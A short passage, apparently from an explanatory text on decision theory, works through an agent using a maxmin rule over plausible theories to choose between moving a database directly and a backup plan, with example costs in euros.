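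The company can use both the price and the list of plausible theories. The agent then applies the maxmin rule of robust planners, but only to the theories on the list. If there is a dependency, the direct move costs €170 on average and the backup plan costs €38, so the agent chooses the backup plan until two clean scans have removed the dependency theory from the list. If a loss cost only €100, the averages would be €30 and €31, and the agent could move the database directly without a scan.
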